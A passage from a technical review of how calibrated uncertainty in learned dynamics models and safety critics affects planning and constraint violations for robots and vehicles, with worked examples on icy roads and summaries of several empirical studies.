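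Selection also favours actions whose costs are hard to predict. Suppose one of the 50 actions crosses ice, and the error in its predicted cost has a standard deviation of 3.2, compared with 1 for the other 49. The true costs are still equal. The planner then picks the icy action 24% of the time, although it is only 2% of the options, and its predicted cost in those cases is too low by about 4.1 on average. A fault that is rare in the test data can therefore be common among the actions the vehicle takes. Wang and colleagues also warn that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

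#### Calibration given all the predictions

Auto-calibration does not prevent this. If the common true cost varies widely from one decision to the next, each prediction can be almost perfectly auto-calibrated on its own, since costs with a predicted value of 20 are spread around 20 with a standard deviation of 1. But the planner also has the other 49 predictions, which contain information that this forecast does not use.

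The stronger requirement is that the stated distribution of each action's cost is correct given all 50 predictions. The planner's choice depends only on those predictions, so it adds no information about the costs, and the interval for the chosen action keeps its 90% coverage. In the example, a forecaster who knows that the true costs are equal would predict the same cost for every action, the average of the 50 predictions, with a standard deviation of 1/√50 = 0.14. If the costs vary around a known mean with a standard deviation of 2, the forecaster would instead move each prediction one fifth of the way towards that mean.

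A Bayesian model makes such corrections automatically if its prior assumptions are right. *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning using deep Gaussian processes* (2020) partly achieves this by drawing the outcomes of all candidate action sequences from one joint distribution. Similar sequences then face consistent dynamics within each simulated future, so their errors are correlated as they should be. A simpler safeguard is to record the prediction for each action the planner chose and test those predictions separately. The engineer has to repeat this test when the planner changes, because the selection effect is larger when the planner compares 500 actions instead of 50.

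### A policy that visits different states

A new policy also changes how often the vehicle meets each kind of state. The constant-width model covers 90% of transitions when 2% of them are icy. If a new policy takes a shortcut on which 20% are icy, coverage drops to

0.8 × 91.1% + 0.2 × 40.5% = 81%

The state-dependent model still covers 90%, because it is right on each surface.

If the engineer knows how the mix will change, importance weighting can predict the new coverage from the old data. Each old transition gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here the weights are 0.20/0.02 = 10 on ice and 0.80/0.98 = 0.82 on dry road, and the weighted coverage is 81%. The large weights make the estimate noisier. The number of equally weighted transitions that would give about the same precision is

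(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which is about 377 for 1,000 old transitions. No weight can help with states that the old policy never visited.

Weighting whole episodes is much harder, because an episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its actions. Suppose the old policy brakes in 50% of steps and the new one in 66%. The average squared weight is 1.10 for one step, 2.7 for ten steps and about 17,000 for 100 steps. A thousand old episodes of 100 steps would then provide less information than one episode from the new policy. For total cost, it is usually better to run the new policy.

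### Safety filters and exchangeability

A safety filter changes the data while the vehicle is running. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it with a safer one if the predicted danger is too high. Cao and Bansal use recorded trajectories to set an upper limit on their filter's uncertainty, which requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. They acknowledge that filtering can violate this assumption if the recordings contain no recovery actions. For example, when the filter makes a vehicle brake hard on ice, the vehicle enters states that ordinary driving never reached. Widening the intervals makes the filter intervene more often, which changes the data again and so does not restore exchangeability.

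Adaptive conformal inference, which Cao and Bansal also use, avoids the assumption by adjusting the intervals during operation. After each step it updates the miss rate it aims for:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the desired miss rate, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ and so widens the next interval. Over T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

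(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

whatever the data, provided that the intervals may become infinitely wide. With Cao and Bansal's values, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this is 0.17 for 100 steps and 0.017 for 1,000.

The guarantee covers only the average over time, so the vehicle's intervals could miss at every step of a short icy stretch if they missed rarely enough on dry road. Cao and Bansal also cap the width of the intervals, since infinite intervals would make the filter useless, but with the cap the guarantee again requires exchangeable trajectories. For their simulated robot arm, the combined theorem guarantees that in at least 95% of trajectories the miss rate over 100 steps is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47.

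A filter also prevents some of the outcomes needed to test the critic. If the critic gives a proposed action a 30% chance of exceeding the budget and the filter replaces that action with braking, the data can't show whether the proposed action would have exceeded the budget. A valid test compares the outcome with the critic's prediction for the action the vehicle carried out. To test the predictions that trigger the filter, the engineer needs a faithful simulator or a place where the vehicle can fail safely.

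### Training on too many violations

Violations are rare, so developers often show them to a critic more often than they occur. This inflates the predicted probabilities. Let π be the share of violations in real operation and π′ their share in training. If the developer picks at random from the violations and from the safe cases, oversampling multiplies the odds of a violation, p/(1 − p), by the same factor in every state. Reversing this gives

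true odds = stated odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)]

If violations are 1% of real cases and 50% of training cases, the correction factor is 1/99. A stated probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the true odds are 1/99 and the true probability is 0.01.

| Stated probability | True probability if trained on 50% violations | If trained on 80% violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.25% |
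| 90% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 20% |

Making the same adjustment to a test set hides the problem. In *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024) predicted the chance that a simulated racing car or a balanced pole would be safe some steps ahead. They resampled both the training and the test data to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so the calibration errors they report apply to a setting where half of all cases are unsafe. If violations are rare in operation, a model perfectly calibrated on such a test would greatly overstate the danger.

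In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) make the opposite claim. Their critic predicts whether a walking robot will avoid a fall in the next few steps. They keep unsafe transitions in a separate buffer, draw 80% of each training batch from it, and write that this helps maintain calibration and reduce missed dangers.

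The claim about missed dangers is plausible. As the policy improves, falls become rare, and a critic trained only on recent data may forget what leads to them. In a test on flat ground with random pushes, the critic classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 17% for a rival predictor, but it classified 7% of safe episodes as unsafe, compared with the rival's 2%. These error rates do not show whether the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and the formula implies that they would not without a correction. If 1% of real cases were unsafe, a critic that fitted such batches perfectly would output 80% where the true probability is 1%. Ju and colleagues partly offset this overestimate by giving less weight to unsafe cases in which the fall is further off, but they also increase it by deliberately combining the ensemble's predictions in a pessimistic way.

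A critic trained with a separate buffer of violations can still be calibrated if the developer corrects its predicted odds afterwards. The correction doesn't change the ranking of states, so a filter with a threshold tuned by trial does not need it, but a planner that must keep the chance of a violation below 5% does. The correction depends on the current policy's violation rate. If that rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a 50% prediction from a critic trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations should be corrected to 0.1% instead of 1%. The correction is exact only if the stored violations resemble the ones that still occur, which is doubtful when most of the stored ones come from older policies.

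## Whether better calibration has improved planning and safety

Better calibration matters to an agent only if it leads to better decisions. Malik and colleagues appear to have been the first to test whether it does for learned dynamics models. They added the single recalibration map described earlier to existing agents and refitted it after each round of data collection.

### Gains in reward

One test used sales records for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The agent ordered perishable goods each day and lost one point for every unit that spoiled and every unit customers wanted but the store lacked. A neural network predicted demand over the next five days. The planner simulated 5,000 random order sequences and placed the first order of the best one. For comparison, a rule of thumb kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand.

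| | Recalibrated model | Original model | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |
| Units spoiled, as a share of units shipped | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Units short, as a share of units shipped | 2.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |

Recalibration reduced the losses by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. Shortages roughly halved, but spoilage more than doubled, from 3,148 units to 7,466. If spoilage had been a cost with a budget of 5,000 units, only the original agent would have met it. A planner given such a budget would have ordered differently, but the example shows that a higher reward does not imply a lower cost.

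A second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With recalibration, an agent based on the ensemble of Chua and colleagues came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the original method needed. On the other control tasks, it did at least as well as the original. The published curves show the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten trials, so they can never fall and would not show an episode that went badly.

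In a third set of tests, the agent repeatedly chose among several options using a linear model's confidence bounds. Recalibration made no difference on synthetic data that fitted the linear model. On census data that did not fit the model, it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200.

None of these tests measured a safety constraint. Malik and colleagues discuss safety only briefly, noting that an agent is more likely to fail if it trusts a miscalibrated 90% region that appears to lie in a safe area.

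The running example suggests that the same correction could do very little for safety. Suppose a planner drives as close to the edge of the road as it can while keeping the predicted chance of crossing it at 5% per step. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, the planner aims for a point 1.645 from the edge. Recalibration moves this point to 1.70 from the edge. The overall rate of crossings falls from 5.5% to the predicted 5.0%, but the rate on ice falls only from 30.4% to 29.8%. With the state-dependent model, the planner aims for a point 5.26 from the edge on ice and crosses the edge on 5% of steps there.

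### A theorem about the value of a policy

Malik and colleagues also proved that, in environments with finitely many states, a policy has the same value under any calibrated model as under the true dynamics. A model is calibrated here if, whenever it assigns probability p to a next state, that state follows a fraction p of the time. A policy's value is its expected discounted reward, averaged over the states it visits in the long run.

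The paper's appendix specifies which cases count. The model must be calibrated over the states and actions that arise when the agent follows the policy under evaluation. Under this premise, the model's probabilities for each next state average out to that state's overall frequency. In the long run, next states have the same distribution as current states, so the average value V satisfies

V = r̄ + γV, or V = r̄ / (1 − γ)

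where r̄ is the average reward per step and γ is the discount factor. The equation is the same for the true dynamics and the calibrated model, which proves the theorem. But anyone who has run the policy can calculate r̄ from the recorded rewards, without a dynamics model. A planner needs a model to predict what would happen under a policy that nobody has run yet, and the theorem does not cover that case.

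A model that ignores the state and action satisfies the premise. Suppose a vehicle approaches a bend, and its current policy brakes 90% of the time. The vehicle leaves the road in 1% of cases when it brakes and 21% when it doesn't, or 3% overall. A model that always predicts 3% is calibrated on this policy's data and correctly estimates the policy's value, but it predicts the same risk whether or not the vehicle brakes. If braking takes any extra time, the planner will stop braking, and the vehicle will leave the road in 21% of cases.

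Recalibrating after the next round of driving raises both predictions to 21%, so braking still appears to have no benefit. A model calibrated for each state and action would show the difference, but the theorem assumes a much weaker form of calibration. Malik and colleagues say that a model must be sharp as well as calibrated. They also concede that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

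### Calibration for threshold decisions

Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, consider decision rules with two possible actions, such as "go ahead if the stated chance of exceeding the budget is at most 5%". They ask whether the forecasts correctly predict the average loss from following the rule.

A critic that is calibrated on average can still underestimate the risk of the episodes a planner accepts. Suppose it gives 600 episodes a 2% chance of exceeding the budget and another 400 a 10% chance, so it predicts 12 + 40 = 52 overruns. If 30 episodes in the first group and 22 in the second exceed the budget, the total matches the prediction. But a planner with a 5% risk limit accepts only the first group, which has 30 overruns instead of the predicted 12.

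Their condition, threshold calibration, is

P(F(Y) ≤ u | F(t) ≤ a) = u for every u, every threshold t and every cut-off a

In words, the PIT values must be uniform among the cases in which a rule chooses one action, which implies that they are also uniform among the cases in which it chooses the other. (Resin and colleagues use the same name for the condition described earlier, but define it differently.) Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when forecasts correctly predict the loss for every such rule, however large the loss from each of the two kinds of mistake.

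The recalibration algorithm finds the threshold and cut-off with the largest error, splits the cases there and fits a separate recalibration map to each side. It repeats this until the largest error is small enough. In tests on several datasets, including one on the length of hospital stays, the algorithm brought predicted losses much closer to actual losses, whereas a single map did not reliably help. The decisions hardly improved, since actual losses were similar to those from the original forecasts or only somewhat lower.

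Sahoo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always states the overall distribution is threshold-calibrated but probably not useful. Their theory also assumes that decisions do not affect the predicted outcome, whereas a vehicle's decision to brake clearly does. In the bend example, the model that always predicts 3% is right about every threshold rule only until the planner acts on that prediction and stops braking.

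### Ranking by risk

Choosing the safest action requires ranking actions by risk, which a calibrated model may not do. Suppose three actions have true violation probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. A critic that predicts 23.3% for each is right on average but can't help a planner choose between them. Predictions of 1%, 2% and 4% would rank the actions perfectly, but they are so badly calibrated that a planner with a 5% limit would accept all three.

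The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores does not change the AUC. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate predicted probabilities.

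The single map for dynamics models has the same limitation. If a violation means that one coordinate exceeds a limit b at the next step, its predicted probability is 1 − F(b) before recalibration and 1 − R(F(b)) afterwards. Because R never decreases, recalibration cannot reverse the order of two actions ranked by this probability. It can still change which actions fall within a 5% risk limit and how the planner weighs risk against reward. The order may also change when the planner combines predictions across several steps or coordinates.

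#### An experiment with four risk signals

In the workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested whether a dynamics model's uncertainty is a good guide to risk. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances in 32 directions but could not directly observe how the obstacles moved. At each step, the planner compared 50 action sequences and added a risk penalty to each.

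Wang compared four penalties. The first was the disagreement within an ensemble. The second came from a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether it ended in a collision. The other two used distance measurements to estimate the time until the robot would come too close to an obstacle, or its smallest distance from one. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision:

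| Weight of the penalty | Ensemble disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUC of the signal | 0.60 | 0.97 | – | 1.00 |

Penalising disagreement did not make the robot safer, but the evidence that it made the robot less safe is weaker. The 8-point rise would have a standard error of 4.6 points if the two sets of 200 episodes were independent. Both sets used the same starting situations, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

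The correlation between the models' disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06, because the models could predict an obstacle's movement well once the robot had seen it. A planner that avoids disagreement therefore steers the robot toward predictable places, including some close to obstacles.

All four dynamics models in the paper passed a test of average calibration, but with no risk penalty their collision rates ranged from 12% to 38%. Passing the test therefore did not mean that a model was safe to plan with. The experiment does not show that calibrated dynamics are useless for safety, because the planner did not use the predicted distributions to calculate the probability of a collision. It only penalised disagreement, which measures uncertainty about the next state, not the chance of a collision.

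Wang limits the conclusion to settings in which important variables are hidden and the cost changes sharply at a boundary. In fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics, disagreement penalties work better. The ensemble also had only three members. The distance signal succeeds partly because a collision is defined by distance. A vehicle has no equally direct measurement of whether it is about to slide.

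### Studies that measure calibration and collisions together

#### Predicting pedestrians

In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) examined how calibration relates to collisions for robots that move through crowds. They trained four kinds of network to predict pedestrians' positions on four recorded datasets. For each of the 16 network-dataset pairs, they compared the usual negative log-likelihood with a new training objective. The new objective rewards accurate mean predictions and standardized errors whose distribution matches the one expected for a Gaussian. They measured calibration by the average gap between stated and observed coverage over 100 levels, then gave the predictions to a planner.

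| Change in the coverage gap | Pairs | Fewer collisions | Same | More collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 3.5 percentage points | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fell by less than 3.5 percentage points | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of these collision rates comes from only 44 to 108 scenarios, and some of the differences amount to one or two runs. The dividing line of 3.5 points was also chosen after seeing the results. The new objective changed the mean predictions as well, so better calibration may not be the only cause. In one case the average position error nearly tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, but collisions fell from 20% to 9%. The safer robots generally took longer routes.

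#### Distorting the uncertainty on purpose

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, changed the stated uncertainty directly. A simulated robot travelled 36 metres along a corridor full of pedestrians. Its planner limited the probability of a collision, which it calculated from the uncertainty about the robot's own position and about the pedestrians' movements. They made each of these too small or too large. The table gives the results for the most crowded corridor, where they count every time step with less than 0.8 metres between the robot and a pedestrian as a collision:

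| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Runs that reached the goal | Average predicted risk | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 0.76% | 4.8% |

Exaggerating the uncertainty about pedestrians made the robot slower but more successful, while exaggerating both uncertainties made it faster but less successful and halved the predicted risk. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which spreading a predicted position over a very large area leaves little probability in any one place, including where a collision would happen.

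A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the model predicts that a pedestrian will pass 2 metres to one side, and a collision means a distance below 0.8 metres. The predicted chance of a collision is 0.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, rises to 19% with 2 metres, and falls to 3% with 20 metres. A planner with a 5% limit would therefore reject the plan at 2 metres of uncertainty but accept it at 20. The edge of a road doesn't cause this problem because it is a limit on one side only. If the predicted position is on the road, more uncertainty always raises the predicted chance of crossing the edge, up to 50%.

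The setting that exaggerated the uncertainty about the robot's position may also have made the position estimate less accurate, so dilution may not explain the whole result. Success fell sharply even when the predicted risk was already close to zero.

In all four rows, the actual collision rate was at least 2.6 times the predicted collision probability. The prediction was too low even when both input uncertainties were too large, so an engineer who checked only the inputs would have expected it to be too high.

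#### Slippery ground

Marques and Berenson varied the calibration of a dynamics model while leaving its mean predictions alone. In the planar simulation described earlier, every run succeeded with regional correction factors and none did with a single factor for the whole map. They repeated the comparison on simulated snowy roads, with 30 runs for each method on each of three maps. The table gives coverage on ice, against a target of 90%, and the share of runs that reached all their goals without a collision:

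| Correction | Map 1: coverage, success | Map 2: coverage, success | Map 3: coverage, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57%, 0% | 57%, 0% | 57%, 0% |
| One factor for the map | 93%, 0% | 86%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| Regional factors, with camera image | 91%, 100% | 91%, 100% | 90%, 100% |
| Regional factors, without camera image | 76%, 0% | 82%, 100% | 80%, 100% |

Coverage on ice did not predict success in these experiments. With a single factor, the prediction regions on the first map covered 93% of outcomes on ice and nearly all outcomes elsewhere, but every run ended in a collision. Without the camera image, coverage was well below the target on the other two maps, but every run succeeded.

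The size of the regions does not explain the difference either. In the planar simulation, the factors that did not use an image enlarged the regions on normal ground more than the single factor did, yet every run with them succeeded. This is probably because these factors depended on speed and action, so the planner could shrink the regions by slowing down. The single factor enlarged them by the same proportion whatever the planner did.

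The planner in this study penalised uncertainty, as in Wang's experiment, but here the approach worked. On slippery ground, unpredictable movement caused the crashes, whereas in Wang's arena the robot could collide with obstacles whose movements the model predicted well. An uncertainty penalty therefore seems more likely to help when crashes result from unpredictable movement.

The evidence is still limited. The robot recognised every obstacle it saw without error, and the theory guarantees coverage for only one step. With 30 successes in 30 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%.

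### Calibrating the dynamics or the violation

The strong condition in the theoretical work is that a dynamics model gives the right distribution for every state and action. It is appealing because a planner can then use the model to calculate the probability of any violation, and an engineer can change the safety limit without retraining the model. Training also uses every transition, including the uneventful ones. Ganguly and colleagues add that if the condition fails, the model's uncertainty is not guaranteed to guide exploration well.

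The alternative is to predict the violation directly and calibrate that probability. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues for a critic calibrated to the true probability that the robot stays safe under its policy, because other safety critics can be inconsistent or needlessly cautious. Such a critic does not need to predict every coordinate and correlation correctly. Its calibration is also easier to check, by comparing predicted probabilities with the frequency of violations. Mao and colleagues found that recalibrating predicted safety probabilities reduced calibration error even over long horizons.

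Direct predictors need examples of violations, and each applies to only one safety limit and one policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested a hazard critic that classifies actions as feasible or infeasible. On three simulated tasks, the critic had classified the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that led to a violation. Some of these classifications may not have been wrong, since a violation also depends on what the policy does afterwards.

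A direct comparison would use the same planner, the same training episodes and the same 5% limit on the predicted chance of a violation. Only the source of that prediction would change:

1. a dynamics model with its original uncertainty
2. the same model after recalibration with a single map
3. the same model with the correct spread in each region, such as dry road and ice
4. the third model with a further correction to the violation probability it predicts
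5. a recalibrated predictor trained directly on violations.

All four dynamics versions should have the same mean predictions, so that differences in accuracy cannot affect the result. The engineer would then run each planner in the true environment and count violations separately on each surface. If the third version keeps to the limit, calibrated one-step dynamics are enough for that task. If the third exceeds the limit but the fourth or fifth does not, the violation probability itself needs calibrating, perhaps because errors build up over several steps or because the planner favours actions whose risk the model underestimates. Because the planner may favour such actions, the engineer should fit the last two corrections on actions that the planner chose.

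The comparison should include one hazard that makes movement unpredictable, such as ice, and one that does not, such as a wall. It would also need about 1,060 independent episodes for each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 8% from one of 5%.
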